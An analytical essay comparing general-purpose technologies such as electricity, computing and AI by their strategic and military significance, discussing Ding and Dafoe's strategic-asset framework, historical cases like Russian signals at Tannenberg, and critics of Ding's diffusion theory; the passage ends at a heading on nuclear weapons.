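# Comparing general-purpose technologies by their strategic and military significance

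## What makes a technology general-purpose, and what makes it strategic

A technology's strategic significance is how much a lead in it increases a state's power over other states. Governments have to judge this whenever they fund research, restrict exports or screen foreign investors, but technologies are hard to compare. A state that leads in jet engines can fly combat aircraft that few rivals can build. A lead in gene editing, the deliberate alteration of DNA in living cells, would improve medicines and crops, and perhaps weapons. A lead in general AI, meaning machines that can do most kinds of intellectual work, would affect almost every office and headquarters.

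Which technological lead is worth most depends on the measure. A lead in the technology with the most users adds most to national income, while a lead in technology already built into finished weapons matters most in a war fought next year. A head of government with limited time might instead ask which technology will turn out badly for the nation if companies and the separate military services handle it on their own. Economists have developed a vocabulary for the first comparison, based on the idea of a general-purpose technology. Political scientists have tried to define "strategic" for the third, and the two labels overlap less than one might expect.

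### The economists' definition

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the idea of a general-purpose technology its standard form in a 1995 paper. Most growth theory at the time treated technology as a single number that multiplied the output of an economy's labour and machines. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg instead proposed that a few particular technologies account for a large share of productivity growth in any period. Ruttan (2008) restates their three tests in *General Purpose Technology, Revolutionary Technology, and Technological Maturity*. The technology must be pervasive, raising productivity in many industries. It must keep improving, so that its costs keep falling. And it must set off further innovation in the industries that use it, which economists call complementarity.

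A technology can spread almost everywhere and still not be general-purpose. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) gives the light bulb as an example. Nearly all work needs light, so the bulb raised output per hour as it spread, but its direct contribution to growth stopped once every workplace had bulbs. The electric dynamo, which turns mechanical energy into current, contributed to growth for longer. Steam-age factories ran all their machines from one central engine through shafts and belts, and replacing that engine with an electric motor saved little energy, according to *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021). The large gains came after owners gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange the machines in the order of production instead of keeping the heaviest users of power near the drive shaft.

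Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar, economists whose three criteria closely match those of Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, divide pervasiveness into *range* and *variety*. Range is how many industries and people use a technology, and variety is how many different things they use it for. A screw has enormous range, since builders and manufacturers everywhere depend on it, but hardly any variety, since it only fastens things together. Computers are also widely used, but for many different purposes, including storing records, calculating statistics and playing films.

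The third test, complementarity, gives governments a reason to support any general-purpose technology. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg modelled it on a simplified history of the semiconductor. If a chipmaker improves its chips, the makers of telephones and machine tools can invent better products, but the chipmaker collects only part of the gain. If a telephone maker then invents something that needs more chips, the larger market pays for more chip research, which also helps toolmakers who contributed nothing. These effects are externalities, benefits or costs of an activity that fall on people other than those who decide on it. Because no firm in the chain earns the full return on its inventions, each invests less than would be best for the economy as a whole, and innovation arrives "too little and too late".

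*General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, a later review by Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, expands the list to six characteristics. Three describe a technology's complementarity with the technologies that support it, with those it makes possible, and with those that go on to change social and political life. The others are a wide array of applications, the absence of close substitutes, and a crude beginning followed by growing complexity. The review then offers two definitions. The stricter one requires many uses across most of the economy. The looser one, which the three prefer, requires only wide use, so it admits the printing press, the railway, the three-masted sailing ship and the airplane, each of which does one broad thing that much of an economy relies on. It also removes the easiest reason for excluding the screw, which would have to be ruled out on other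 grounds, presumably that it no longer changes much.

### Dual use, aircraft and Field's doubt

Officials more often speak of dual-use technology, meaning technology with at least one civilian use and one military use. Every general-purpose technology is dual-use. Armed forces move goods, keep records, treat the sick and send messages much as civilian organisations do, so anything that has spread through most of an economy will have military uses too. But a dual-use technology need not be general-purpose. Jet engines, for example, have few uses beyond powering airliners and fighters, though related engines drive some ships and generators.

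Aircraft as a whole are the disputed case. Vernon Ruttan, an economist who studied how military spending feeds civilian technology, counted them as a general-purpose technology in a 2006 book. Most lists leave them out, and Ding and Dafoe cite a survey by the economic historian Alexander Field in which aircraft appeared on none of the lists. They agree with the omission because, although aircraft kept improving and combined well with other technologies, aircraft propulsion has too few kinds of use. They add a rough test based on language. People speak of the electrification or computerisation of an army, but nobody has needed an equivalent word for aircraft engines.

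Bekar and colleagues' looser definition still includes the airplane. Whether it qualifies depends on whether carrying passengers, cargo and bombs by air counts as one use or several, which no measurement can settle. The classification of many other technologies also depends on how strict the reader is. Ruttan also counted nuclear power, space communication and vaccines as general-purpose technologies, and expected biotechnology to become the important one of the early twenty-first century. If the category is that broad, aerospace, nuclear power and gene editing belong in it alongside electricity, and the distinction between broad and narrow technologies loses most of its usefulness.

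Field doubts that economic history needs the category of general-purpose technology. In 2011, he observed that some single-purpose inventions, such as the cotton gin, had large effects on productivity, while some inventions with many purposes, such as the felt-tipped pen, had very small ones. He also questioned whether the histories of steam, electricity and computing are similar enough to belong in one category.

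Bekar and colleagues reply that the pen has many close substitutes and so fails their test, and that nothing in the theory stops a narrow invention from mattering a great deal. They also accept that the category has blurred edges, since economists reason usefully about monopolies and competitive markets even though real industries range between the two. A technology may take decades to become general-purpose, as the electronic computer did, which clearly did not qualify in 1950 and clearly did by 1990. This is a good defence of the category as a way of sorting technologies, but it concedes half of Field's case, because they treat breadth and size of effect as separate properties. Their discussion of lasers also separates the two. Astronomers, hospitals and shops all use lasers, which have all six characteristics, but lasers caused no upheaval because they fitted into the existing economy.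 The term "general-purpose" therefore describes how a technology's effects spread and leaves open how much power they give one state over another.

### A formula for strategic assets

People have used "strategic" at least as loosely. Some writers apply it to anything with a military use, others to goods that have no substitute, others again to industries in which early entrants earn lasting profits. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, draw these usages together by asking what the top of a government needs to attend to. A strategic asset, in their sense, is a good or technology that needs the attention of the highest levels of the state because firms and individual military services will not manage it well for the nation. They put this as a product:

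**Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization**

Importance is the asset's economic and military usefulness. The externality is the gap between private and public interest described above. Ding and Dafoe extend it from firms to navies and air forces, since each service also puts its own concerns first. "Nationalization" here means the degree to which the externality helps or harms one nation relative to its rivals, not state ownership.

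The three factors multiply, so a very low value for any one of them makes the product low. The M240 machine gun is essential to infantry, but most countries can easily build or buy such guns, so they don't need a president's attention. A brewing technique might give its first user a lasting advantage through experience, but it would not make a great power significantly richer or stronger. Basic medical research benefits people far beyond the laboratory that pays for it, including rivals. Such research may well deserve public money, though not on strategic grounds. Ding and Dafoe attach no units to the factors, and the formula works more as a checklist than as a calculation.

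They then distinguish three ways the externality can arise, and call each one a logic. The *cumulative* logic covers assets with high barriers to entry, where experience, scale or an early start keeps newcomers out. The *infrastructure* logic covers assets whose benefits spread through a whole economy or military, so that no single firm or service has reason to pay for enough of them. The *dependency* logic covers essential goods that have few suppliers and few substitutes, so that supply can be cut off. Their examples follow, simplified to a yes or no on each factor.

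| Logic | Important, but no externality | Externality, but no national advantage | All three factors present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | Steel since the 1990s | ITER, a fusion project of 35 nations | Aircraft engines since 1945 |
| Infrastructure | Real estate | Publications in basic science | Recombinant DNA since 1980 |
| Dependency | Wheat | Ozone | Integrated circuits since 1980 |

Jet engines are the clearest cumulative case. Research is expensive, each generation of engine builds on experience with the last, and a company that enters late may lose money for many years before it has anything to sell. Private investors therefore tend to stay away even when the nation would benefit. China's manufacturers still trailed the leaders after years of state support. Know-how also stays largely within the firms that have it, so their home countries keep the advantage.

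Railways in the United States between about 1850 and 1890 illustrate the infrastructure logic. Railway companies collected fares and freight charges, but they could not charge for all the wider benefits. Workers moved to better jobs, factories grew large because they could reach distant customers, and wholesale markets developed for food that would once have spoiled on the way. Because track is fixed in place, most of these gains stayed inside the country.

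Radar is an example of the same logic within a military. The German navy began work on it in the early 1930s and shared nothing with the air force. Two days after Britain declared war in 1939, German radar detected a British bomber raid, but no fighters went up to meet it because nobody had arranged for the radar units to communicate with the fighter units. Britain's early sets were less advanced, but the British connected them in a single air defence system.

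Nitrates in the First World War illustrate dependency. Germany needed them for explosives, Chile produced almost 80 percent of the world's supply, and the British blockade stopped the shipments. In peacetime, a German explosives maker had good reason to buy from Chile, since a wartime cut-off would harm the army and the nation, not the firm. Germany might have lost the war much sooner if its chemists had not developed a way to make nitrogen compounds synthetically. Ding and Dafoe consider nitrates strategic only from 1914 to 1918.

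They date most of their examples, and the dates show how far being strategic diverges from being general-purpose. Electricity counts as strategic for industrial great powers from 1890 to 1920. Once every great power has electrified, a head of government has little left to correct. Electricity is still a general-purpose technology, and Bekar and colleagues expect it to remain one for a long time. Aircraft engines are not a general-purpose technology by the stricter definition, but they have been strategic since 1945.

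Few things matter more to a state's survival than nuclear weapons, yet Ding and Dafoe note that they may score low on externality. A government orders its own warheads, pays for them, guards them and decides on their use. If it already takes the full costs and benefits into account, its interests match the nation's. Warheads also do not fit the dependency logic, since a state does not have to keep buying them from abroad. By the same reasoning, the externality score would have been higher in the late 1930s, when fission research was scattered among university laboratories and hardly anyone considered its military consequences.

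The example also shows the formula's limit. The formula identifies where a government's attention would add something, but a technology can score low and still confer considerable power. Which lead would be worth most depends mainly on the first factor, importance, which Ding and Dafoe leave largely to others.

### The American lists of the 1980s

Ding and Dafoe applied the framework to the American response to Japan's technological rise. From the late 1980s, federal agencies, academics and industry associations published dozens of lists of "critical technologies". The lists were mostly based on how useful a technology was, and few took account of whether firms were already supporting its development. A national panel began work in 1990 on the question "what is a critical technology", but it gave no criteria and left the matter to the judgement of 13 people.

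Some of the errors came from including too much. A 1986 Department of Commerce report announced a trade deficit in high-technology industries, but the category covered all kinds of office machines, including scales and cash registers. When analysts counted high-technology products instead of whole industries, a $17 billion deficit for 1985 to 1988 became a $3.5 billion surplus. Also in 1986, the US government declared the entire machine-tool industry strategic and negotiated limits on imports from Japan and other countries. Many of these tools were standard models made in several countries, and the limits held back new suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain that were reducing American dependence on Japan. That dependence was a real risk only for a few specialised tools, such as machines for grinding ceramics.

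Officials overlooked other strategic assets. In November 1988 the clothing company Avtex announced it was closing, and the Pentagon discovered that Avtex was the only producer of a rayon fibre used in missiles and rockets. Replacements existed, but certifying them would have taken longer than the stock of fibre would last, so officials had to negotiate a deal to keep the company open. Software was a larger omission. American weapons systems used some 400 programming languages and variants. The Pentagon's remedy was a common language called Ada, but the budget of the Ada office peaked at $7 million, and the Air Force sent nobody to the conference on standards. Ada also cut the military off from commercial software, which was advancing faster.

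Policymakers got some things right, such as protecting supercomputers more actively than steel. Experience with one generation of supercomputers carried over to the next, while steel production methods had become standard and spread easily.

The people who devised the framework made all these judgements in hindsight and present them only as an illustration. The machine tools case shows why they cannot be proof. Japan's economic troubles in the following years weakened its toolmakers, and the American vulnerability went away even though no one had drawn up a better list.

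### AI and AGI

AI shows all three logics, and Ding and Dafoe rank infrastructure first because they expect AI, as a general-purpose technology, to bring benefits that spread widely and arrive slowly, making it hard for private investors to capture most of the gain. The strength of the cumulative logic depends on the application. An advanced military will struggle to keep a lead in image recognition for reconnaissance, which draws directly on open civilian research, but may find it easier to keep one in complex weapons that need AI built into many other parts. They think dependency, above all on chips and the machines that make them, has drawn more than its share of official attention. The dependency logic can also conflict with the cumulative logic. When they wrote, American firms held about half the world market in chipmaking equipment. Refusing to sell to China exploits China's dependence,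 but it also takes revenue from those firms and may hand it to European and Japanese competitors.

This ranking depends on AI being a general-purpose technology, and evidence that it is one has grown since 2021. Baily and colleagues found substantial evidence that generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, meets all three criteria. They also class it with inventions that make research itself more efficient, such as the microscope. The International Monetary Fund, or IMF (2025), similarly judged that AI is probably both a distinct general-purpose technology and a new method of invention. The second class matters for comparisons of power because a lead in a research tool could produce leads in other fields, an effect the three criteria only partly cover.

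Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a narrower idea than AI. Baily and colleagues use "AI" as an umbrella term for algorithms that imitate human thought, communication and choice, from programs that recognise faces to ones that write essays. AGI is AI that can perform most valuable cognitive tasks at or above human level, with some autonomy. Writers define AGI differently, depending on which tasks they count and how much supervision they allow.

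AI in the broad sense and AGI are also general in different ways. AI is general because engineers can build one system to read X-rays, another to steer a drone and a third to forecast demand for spare parts, each with its own data and development costs. An AGI would be general as a single system, able to plan a supply route and then work on the design of an engine without being rebuilt. Large generative models fall somewhere between the two, since one model may already write code, stories and mathematical proofs.

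A country could lead in AI, with the best chips and the widest industrial use, and another country could still build AGI first. AGI might also change the externality. With AI in general, the concern in Ding and Dafoe's framework is that companies will invest too little because they collect too little of the benefit. A company that owned an AGI might collect a great deal of the benefit, and a government would then have more reason to worry about harm to everyone else.

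## The view that broad technologies decide power by spreading

Lasers have many uses but caused no upheaval, so anyone who thinks broad technologies decide power has to explain how a technology's wide use makes a country stronger. The fullest explanation is in *Engines of Power*, which Ding and Dafoe published in its final form in 2023. They compare military effectiveness to economic productivity. Economists study how efficiently a country turns labour and machines into goods, and military scholars define effectiveness in nearly the same way, as "the process by which armed forces convert resources into fighting power". Steam, electricity and computers raised economic productivity, but only after long delays and mostly through other inventions built around them. Ding and Dafoe expect armed forces to follow the same pattern, in what they call a general-purpose military transformation.

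They admit that the analogy between militaries and economies is imperfect. A firm that uses electricity badly loses customers to one that uses it well. But an army and a navy share a mission and a source of funding, and neither really finds out how good it is until there is a war. Progress is therefore harder to measure in a military than in an economy.

### Two paths to military power

A general-purpose technology affects military power directly through its military uses. Armed forces use computers to process data for choosing targets, moving supplies and breaking codes. Most military uses of computers are routine and add very little, such as working out a unit's budget, but reading the enemy's messages may win a campaign. Ding and Dafoe hold that the effect on military power depends on the whole range of uses, and that nobody can list them in advance because many depend on future inventions.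 They contrast this with nuclear fission, which changed strategy in unpredictable ways but had, in their view, essentially one military application, the bomb. Fission reactors also power submarines and aircraft carriers, but fission still has few military uses.

A general-purpose technology can increase military power indirectly, by making the whole economy more productive. Its improvements in many industries add up, and the country can then build more and better weapons from the same labour and materials. A single invention seldom has such a broad effect. The economic historian Robert Fogel concluded in 1964 that even the railway had not contributed overwhelmingly to what the United States could produce.

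Ding and Dafoe rely on the political scientist Michael Beckley for the last link in this chain, from a productive economy to an effective army. In a 2010 study of hundreds of battles and wars between 1898 and 1987, Beckley found that military effectiveness went together with economic productivity, as distinct from the size of the economy. More efficient economies turned their resources into superior weapons and better military organisation, and they supplied recruits who could handle complicated equipment. The finding supports the indirect path, but it concerns productivity from any source, so a country that became efficient through good schools and honest courts would presumably fight better too.

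If both paths exist, a broad technology gives a state a lead that is hard for rivals to close. Once its economy has absorbed electricity or computing, every branch of its forces gains, including in weapons not yet designed. Rivals can copy or counter a new missile, but they cannot catch up with a whole economy by stealing blueprints.

### How armed forces took up electricity

Ding and Dafoe test these claims on electricity, which became practical on a large scale after the dynamo of 1866 and the transformer of 1886. Lighting was an early military use, and French troops used searchlights to expose the Prussians at night during the siege of Paris in the Franco-Prussian War of 1870 and 1871. Other armies and navies soon bought their own, and in 1898 all the forts in New York harbour received dynamos to power searchlights.

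Electricity took longer to change gunnery. The British navy introduced electric firing in the early 1870s, but the larger gain came from director firing, in which a central director uses a single trigger to fire a ship's guns together. By 1914, according to Ding and Dafoe, about half the British battlefleet had director firing, and the whole fleet had central stations that used electrical instruments to calculate ranges. The dreadnought, the new battleship that many scholars treat as the key military innovation of the period, depended on this equipment to hit targets at long range.

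Wireless had the most varied effects. In 1904 the Russians jammed the signals of Japanese battleships in the first use of electronic warfare. During the First World War the British tracked German vessels by their radio traffic, and by one assessment this did more than anything else to defeat the U-boats. British codebreakers read the Zimmermann telegram, in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance, and its disclosure helped bring the United States into the war.

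The spread was slow and uneven, as Ding and Dafoe's dates for two families of inventions show.

| Use of electricity | First military version | First use in war | Widespread adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wireless in navies | British fleet, 1900 | Russo-Japanese War, 1904–05 | Patchy global network in the Royal Navy, 1914 |
| Wireless in air forces | 1916–18 | First World War, with very little effect | Germany, 1938 |
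| Electric firing at sea | British navy, early 1870s | First World War | About half the British battlefleet, 1914 |
| Electrically driven guns on land | American miniguns, 1950s | Vietnam War, 1960s | 10,000 American miniguns, 1960s |

The last row is the weakest because a very fast machine gun of the 1950s is more a new weapon than a late copy of naval fire control, so we can learn little from its date about how slowly armies adopted electricity. The other rows are stronger, and there is good evidence of what delayed the United States Navy. It could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to adopt it fully, because senior officers saw that a captain who could be reached by radio was no longer in full control of his ship.

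Radar came later still. It relies on the reflection of radio waves, which Heinrich Hertz discovered in 1888, but militaries made little use of it before the Second World War. The Office of Scientific Research and Development, the American agency that coordinated military research from 1941, then spent $128 million of its $457 million on radar and radar countermeasures, more than on anything else. One estimate, based on interrogations of German gunners and radar scientists, is that Allied countermeasures made German anti-aircraft fire 70 to 75 percent less effective. But the largest sum in American wartime research went to a narrow technology, the atomic bomb, which had a separate army budget of about $2 billion.

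Almost nobody predicted this. Magazine writers of the 1890s and 1900s promised electric rays that would destroy whole armies. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who invented more than 130 devices and pressed the navy to electrify, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". In the 1930s the British Air Ministry, alarmed by rumours of a German death ray, asked the physicist Robert Watson-Watt to look into the idea. He answered that using radio to detect aircraft was more promising than using it to destroy them.

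The evidence for the indirect path is weaker. Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power installed in American factories in 1899 and 55 percent in 1919, and they made mass production possible. Britain had 154 military aeroplanes in August 1914, and four years later its factories were building 30,000 a year. In the Second World War American industry built more than 250,000 aircraft, more than Britain and Germany combined. Ding and Dafoe attribute much of this to cheap and plentiful electricity. But governments at war also put more money and workers into arms factories, and nobody has separated that effect from the contribution of the motors. The American government did treat electricity as a bottleneck during the First World War, when its War Industries Board restricted civilian use of power in the main industrial centres.

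### Industrial dependency and the Russian test

Some militaries benefited far more from electricity than others. Ding and Dafoe explain the difference with the industrial dependency hypothesis, the claim that a general-purpose technology favours militaries that can draw on a strong civilian industry in it. Such a technology has many more civilian uses than military ones, so civilian firms direct its development, employ most of the people who understand it and set its technical standards. The military has to get what it needs from them. Other dual-use technologies create less dependence. Military and civilian aircraft parts have diverged, and a state can keep a strong nuclear arsenal without being strong in every civilian use of nuclear technology.

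American records show this dependence. Before the First World War, an electrician-sergeant in the army earned about $40 a month, while a civilian of similar skill earned about $100. Fiske complained that the navy's best electricians, both officers and enlisted men, kept leaving for colleges and companies. The army also preferred direct current for its coastal forts until 1898, although civilian utilities were moving to alternating current. Running separate plants proved expensive, and the army eventually adopted the civilian system.

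For Britain, Ding and Dafoe examined the files of more than eight thousand men who appealed against conscription to a tribunal in Middlesex between 1916 and 1918. Some argued that they served the nation better in their civilian jobs. Electrical workers made up a far larger share of this group than workers in chemicals, steel or submarines. That fits the hypothesis, though it may partly reflect which trades were common in Middlesex.

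The hypothesis also contradicts the political scientists Daniel Drezner and Michael Horowitz, who expect commercially driven technologies to narrow the gaps between militaries by spreading quickly to laggards. To test the two views on electricity, Ding and Dafoe compare Britain with Russia, both great powers in 1914. Russia did not reach Britain's 1910 level of electricity production per person until 1930. It had no leading electrical companies and bought high-voltage transformers and measuring instruments abroad. When the First World War cut off these imports, Russian firms could not make replacements, even with help from the country's war industry committee.

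Russia suffered the consequences in August 1914 at Tannenberg, where a German army took about 100,000 Russian prisoners. One of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones and a few Morse machines. The Russians also lacked people who could encrypt radio messages, so the Germans read their detailed marching orders. George Back, a former chief signal officer in the American army, and the military historian George Thompson judged that the defeat "was largely due to an almost total lack of signal communication".

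The Russian military had tried hard to avoid this. It paid for research and foreign travel, trained scientists, subsidised manufacturers and tested equipment for them. It even led the world in some areas. Russian electric mines damaged two British ships in the Crimean War, and in 1877 the Japanese sent a delegation to learn from the Russian mine school. But the mine specialists were one of very few skilled groups in the country, and their skill did not spread to the rest of the forces.

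Ding and Dafoe use the submarine to rule out simpler explanations, such as that Russia lagged because it was much poorer than Britain or because its generals disliked new machines. Like electricity, the submarine disrupted warfare, and it reached the same navies in the same years. The United States Navy introduced the *Holland*, usually considered the first modern submarine, in 1900, and by 1913 all the leading navies had substantial submarine fleets. But submarines did little except attack ships and scout, and they had almost no civilian use. If poverty or conservatism had held Russia back, it should have trailed as badly in submarines as it did in telephones.

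Russia stayed fairly close to the leading countries in submarine technology. It began the First World War with 18 diesel-electric submarines and had two classes, the *Bars* and the *Morzh*, that matched the best foreign boats. In 1912 it launched the *Krab*, the first submarine designed to lay mines. In the Baltic, British submarines sank 15 merchant vessels during the war, and the *Bars* boats sank eight in 1916 and 1917. Russian boats sank or captured another 25 ships in the Black Sea. The Baltic comparison somewhat overstates Russian performance, since the British boats there were a small detachment far from their own dockyards.

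The comparison is ingenious, but it does not fully separate generality from overall development. One problem is that submarines ran on electricity. Better batteries had lengthened the time they could stay submerged, and the 2021 draft of Ding and Dafoe's paper described submarines as one of electricity's applications. Russia relied on Germany for diesel-electric engines, and the outbreak of war exposed this as one of the main weaknesses of its submarine force. The case that was supposed to be free of electrical dependence thus shows some, which supports the industrial dependency hypothesis but weakens the comparison.

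The two technologies also differ in scale. Eighteen submarines need a few hundred skilled men and a couple of good shipyards, which a poor empire can assemble if its navy cares enough. Signals for an army of millions need tens of thousands of trained people and a lot of equipment. Ding and Dafoe would reply that this is what generality means, because a broad technology demands a broad base of skill. But such a base is also much of what economists mean by development, so the effects of generality and development are hard to separate. Beckley's finding adds to this difficulty, since he would expect Russia to fight less effectively than Britain whatever the technology.

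A better test would compare two rich countries, one strong in the technology and one weak. Ding and Dafoe wrote in their draft that the hypothesis holds "even among developed states", but the Russian case cannot show this. Radar in 1939 offers slight evidence against it, since Britain gained more than Germany from less advanced sets. Between industrial equals, organisation may matter more than the civilian base. The Russian evidence supports the narrower claim that a military cannot electrify far beyond the economy around it, however much it spends.

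### Three industrial revolutions

*Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Ding, 2024) extends the argument from armed forces to whole economies. In the 1980s, Americans feared that Japan would become the leading economic power by dominating new industries such as consumer electronics and semiconductors (Wellisz, 2024, *Tomorrow's Electricity*). That fear fitted leading-sector theory, which attributes a state's rise to early dominance of new, fast-growing industries. Ding thinks this theory misreads history. According to Princeton University Press's summary of the book, it matters less which state introduced an innovation than which state adapted to it and used it on a large scale.

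In the book, Ding measures success by long-run productivity, not victory in war. He explains in a ChinaTalk interview, *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, that economic power is the most fungible kind and that a state can convert it into military strength. But whether a state does so is a political decision. Japan, for example, grew very rich after 1945 while keeping its forces small.

The *Asia Policy* roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) sets out the historical cases before criticising them. Britain led the first industrial revolution because mechanisation spread through many of its industries. Its trade associations supported a large class of mechanical and civil engineers and connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs, and mechanics' institutes held evening lectures.

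In the late nineteenth century, Germany had the top scientists and dominated the chemical industry. The United States still became the productivity leader, largely through machine tools and interchangeable parts, which were useful in many trades. It also spread basic chemical processes across more of its industries than Germany did.

The third case, Japan, carries more weight than the other two because the rival theory predicted a change of leader that never came. *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, a review published by the Foundation for American Innovation, finds the case particularly effective for the same reason. Japan excelled in semiconductors, computer hardware and consumer electronics in the 1980s, but American firms and offices used computers more widely, and the productivity boom of the 1990s followed. Ding and Dafoe calculate that even between 2000 and 2005, the United States had nearly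 twice as many computers per person as Japan.

Ding attributes these differences to what he calls skill infrastructure, the education and training that widens the pool of engineers who can work with a particular general-purpose technology. A few brilliant inventors can start a technology, but fitting it into thousands of workplaces takes many competent people with shared knowledge. The institutions change over time, from mechanics' institutes to university degrees in computer science, but Ding finds that they serve the same purpose.

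With only three histories, a historian can often find the pattern he is looking for. Ding therefore adds a statistical test on a wider set of countries, relating training in software engineering to the spread of computers. This test addresses his theory's link between skills and the spread of technology. The link between that spread and a change of leading power still rests on the histories, because such changes have been too rare for statistics to help.

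The theory implies that the United States is better placed than China to gain power from AI. Ding judges China by its weaker software engineering base and the smaller number of its companies that have adopted AI, rather than by its rising research spending, publications and patents. Ding and Dafoe make a similar argument about military power. They expect AI to matter more in communications, intelligence, logistics and decision support than in autonomous weapons, and they would rather a military had ties to a wide base of AI engineers than to a few star researchers. If AI takes as long as electricity did, they note, its full effects might not arrive until around the 2050s.

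### The critics and Ding's reply

The reviewers in *Asia Policy* mostly accept that earlier writers paid too much attention to leading sectors. Drezner finds Ding persuasive on this point but doubts that the theory is very useful for prediction. He argues that if nobody can tell in advance which technologies are general-purpose, the claim that they matter most explains little beyond the past. Green technology, for example, might spread further than AI, and it would need different institutions.

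Ding answers that one can get some warning. The economist Sergio Petralia, for example, takes the patents that use a technology's vocabulary and counts how many classes of technology they belong to. A high count suggests that inventors in many fields have found a use for the technology. This reply is fair but limited, because the signal should come well before any change in productivity statistics but only after the technology has begun to spread.

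Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, political scientists at the University of California, Irvine, raise the harder problem of how to identify good training systems beforehand. If the only evidence that a country had the right institutions is that its technology spread, the theory is circular. Ding concedes that he does not specify the exact arrangements. He suggests that decentralised systems may respond faster when the demand for skills shifts, but leaves the question to later research. The statistical test partly protects the theory from the charge of circularity because it measures training and computer use separately.

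Wei and Solingen also ask whether AI is a special case, because it may replace workers quickly and so help drive its own spread. If so, a wide base of engineers would matter much less than it did for electricity, and so would the American advantage that Ding derives from that base.

Most of the reviewers notice that the theory largely leaves out politics. Drezner calls it "apolitical" because Ding says little about the trade-offs involved in spreading a technology or about who wins and loses. Wei and Solingen give the example of American efforts under President Trump to block renewable energy, which may have general-purpose potential. Ding agrees that the subject needs work and suggests that spreading a technology benefits many people a little, while support for a single industry benefits a small group who will lobby for it.

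Wei and Solingen add that the book concentrates on domestic institutions, although states now adopt technologies through foreign suppliers, platforms and standards. Ding's own work with Dafoe provides a good example in the Russian electrical industry, which was helpless once the war had stopped its imports.

The sharpest exchange is over why Japan failed to overtake the United States. David Kang, who studies East Asian international relations, thinks Japan simply had too few people and that the diffusion of computers mattered little. He puts Japan's population in the 1990s at about a third of America's, so each Japanese person would have had to produce three times as much as each American for Japan to draw level. China, with four times the American population, needs only a quarter of American output per person. Kang also blames Japan's complacent political culture.

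Ding replies that population was about half, not a third, and that total output is the wrong measure of power. He follows Beckley, who multiplies a country's gross domestic product (GDP) by its GDP per person, because a large poor population consumes resources that a state might otherwise use abroad. If China matched American GDP with a quarter of American output per person, its score on Beckley's index would be a quarter of the American one, whereas Kang would call the two countries equal.

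Ding's figures for Japan are less convincing. He says that in the early 1990s Japan's GDP per person peaked at about 85 percent of the American level and its total GDP at 71 percent. But a country with half the population and 85 percent of the output per person would have a total of about 43 percent. The two numbers must come from different ways of converting yen into dollars, and on the conversion less favourable to Japan, its challenge was smaller than Ding makes it look. Kang's explanation still holds in part. Slow computerisation may have held Japan back, but the country's smaller population would have made overtaking the United States very difficult anyway.

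Victor Seow, a historian of technology at Harvard, is the most sympathetic of the reviewers, since historians in his field have long complained that others confuse technology with invention. He would like Ding to go further by studying maintenance and everyday use. He retells a story by Nikolai Leskov in which Russian craftsmen fit horseshoes to a mechanical flea, while the army ruins its muskets by cleaning them with brick dust. Seow also asks who decides that a technology has spread successfully, since official accounts tend to overstate success.

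Drezner's last complaint is that if a technology takes decades to affect national power, even far-sighted politicians have little reason to act, and the best grand strategy may fail because another country adopted something faster a generation earlier. Ding cites the training programmes in the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 American law subsidising chipmaking, as proof that governments sometimes invest for the long run. Otherwise he makes no apology, saying his job was to find out how technological revolutions affect the rise and fall of great powers. But he thinks leaders can learn from the theory what to avoid. In his view, the United States should not turn away Chinese students who would add to its supply of AI engineers, and its policymakers worry too much about advanced inventions leaking to China.

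## The view that a few hard-to-copy technologies decide power

Many scholars of international politics believe that power comes from a handful of industries or weapons that rivals cannot reproduce. If so, it matters a great deal when an advanced invention leaks abroad, whereas it would matter little if power came from using a technology widely. Theorists of leading sectors trace the rise of world powers to the profits of new industries. Nuclear strategists point out that the atomic bomb transformed relations between great powers with almost no help from civilian users. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli 2019) argues that the best combat aircraft have become so complex that a rival can steal the blueprints and still fail to build one.

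### The profits of arriving first

*The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (Ding 2021) describes leading-sector theory as working through monopoly profits. In this theory, a breakthrough creates an industry in one country, where firms have hardly any foreign competitors for a few decades. They charge high prices and spend the profits on research and bigger plants, which makes it even harder for others to enter. The government taxes the new wealth, or borrows against it, and pays for a fleet or an army. In time foreigners learn the methods, profits fall, and the lead passes to whichever country dominates the next group of industries.

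The American political scientist Robert Gilpin explained the rise and decline of dominant states partly in this way in the 1970s and 1980s. *Leading Sectors and World Powers* (Modelski and Thompson, 1996) applies the theory to the longest period. It connects Portugal's rise with West African gold and Indian pepper, and the Dutch Republic's with trade in the Baltic and Asia. Britain led twice, first through trade with America and Asia and later through cotton, iron and railways. The American lead began with steel, chemicals and electricity and continued with cars, aircraft and electronics. In Modelski and Thompson's account, the new industries came first and paid for a navy with more than half of the world's sea power. Spain, France and Germany each challenged the leading state and lost.

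Electricity and railways both appear on this list, so Modelski and Thompson disagree with Ding only partly about which technologies matter. They also disagree about who gains from them. Modelski and Thompson look for the country that makes and sells the new product, while Ding looks for the country that uses it in the most workplaces.

Concentration may also affect how peaceful the world is. Rasler and Thompson, in *Global War and the Political Economy of Structural Change*, expect less conflict among the major powers when one state holds most of the economic and military means of acting worldwide, though they call this a possibility, not a guarantee.

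The long historical record is weaker evidence for this view than it appears. Modelski and Thompson tie each change of leader to waves of growth lasting forty to sixty years, but economists still dispute whether such waves exist. In *Energy, K-Waves, Lead Economies*, Thompson lists nine proposed causes, including prices, energy transitions, population and war, and accepts that each has some merit. With so many possible causes and only four or five leaders to compare, a historian can fit the waves to the record without learning much about what drove that history.

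Japan's failure to overtake the United States in the 1990s is the hardest case for the theory. In the roundtable by Drezner and colleagues, Wei and Solingen partly defend the theory by suggesting that countries with early monopolies may also be more likely to spread a technology through their own economies. The cotton industry fits this pattern, since Britain both invented the spinning machines and filled its mills with them. If the pattern holds generally, dominating an industry would be an early stage of the process Ding describes, and Japan would be an exception that still needs explaining.

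### Nuclear weapons and the second strike

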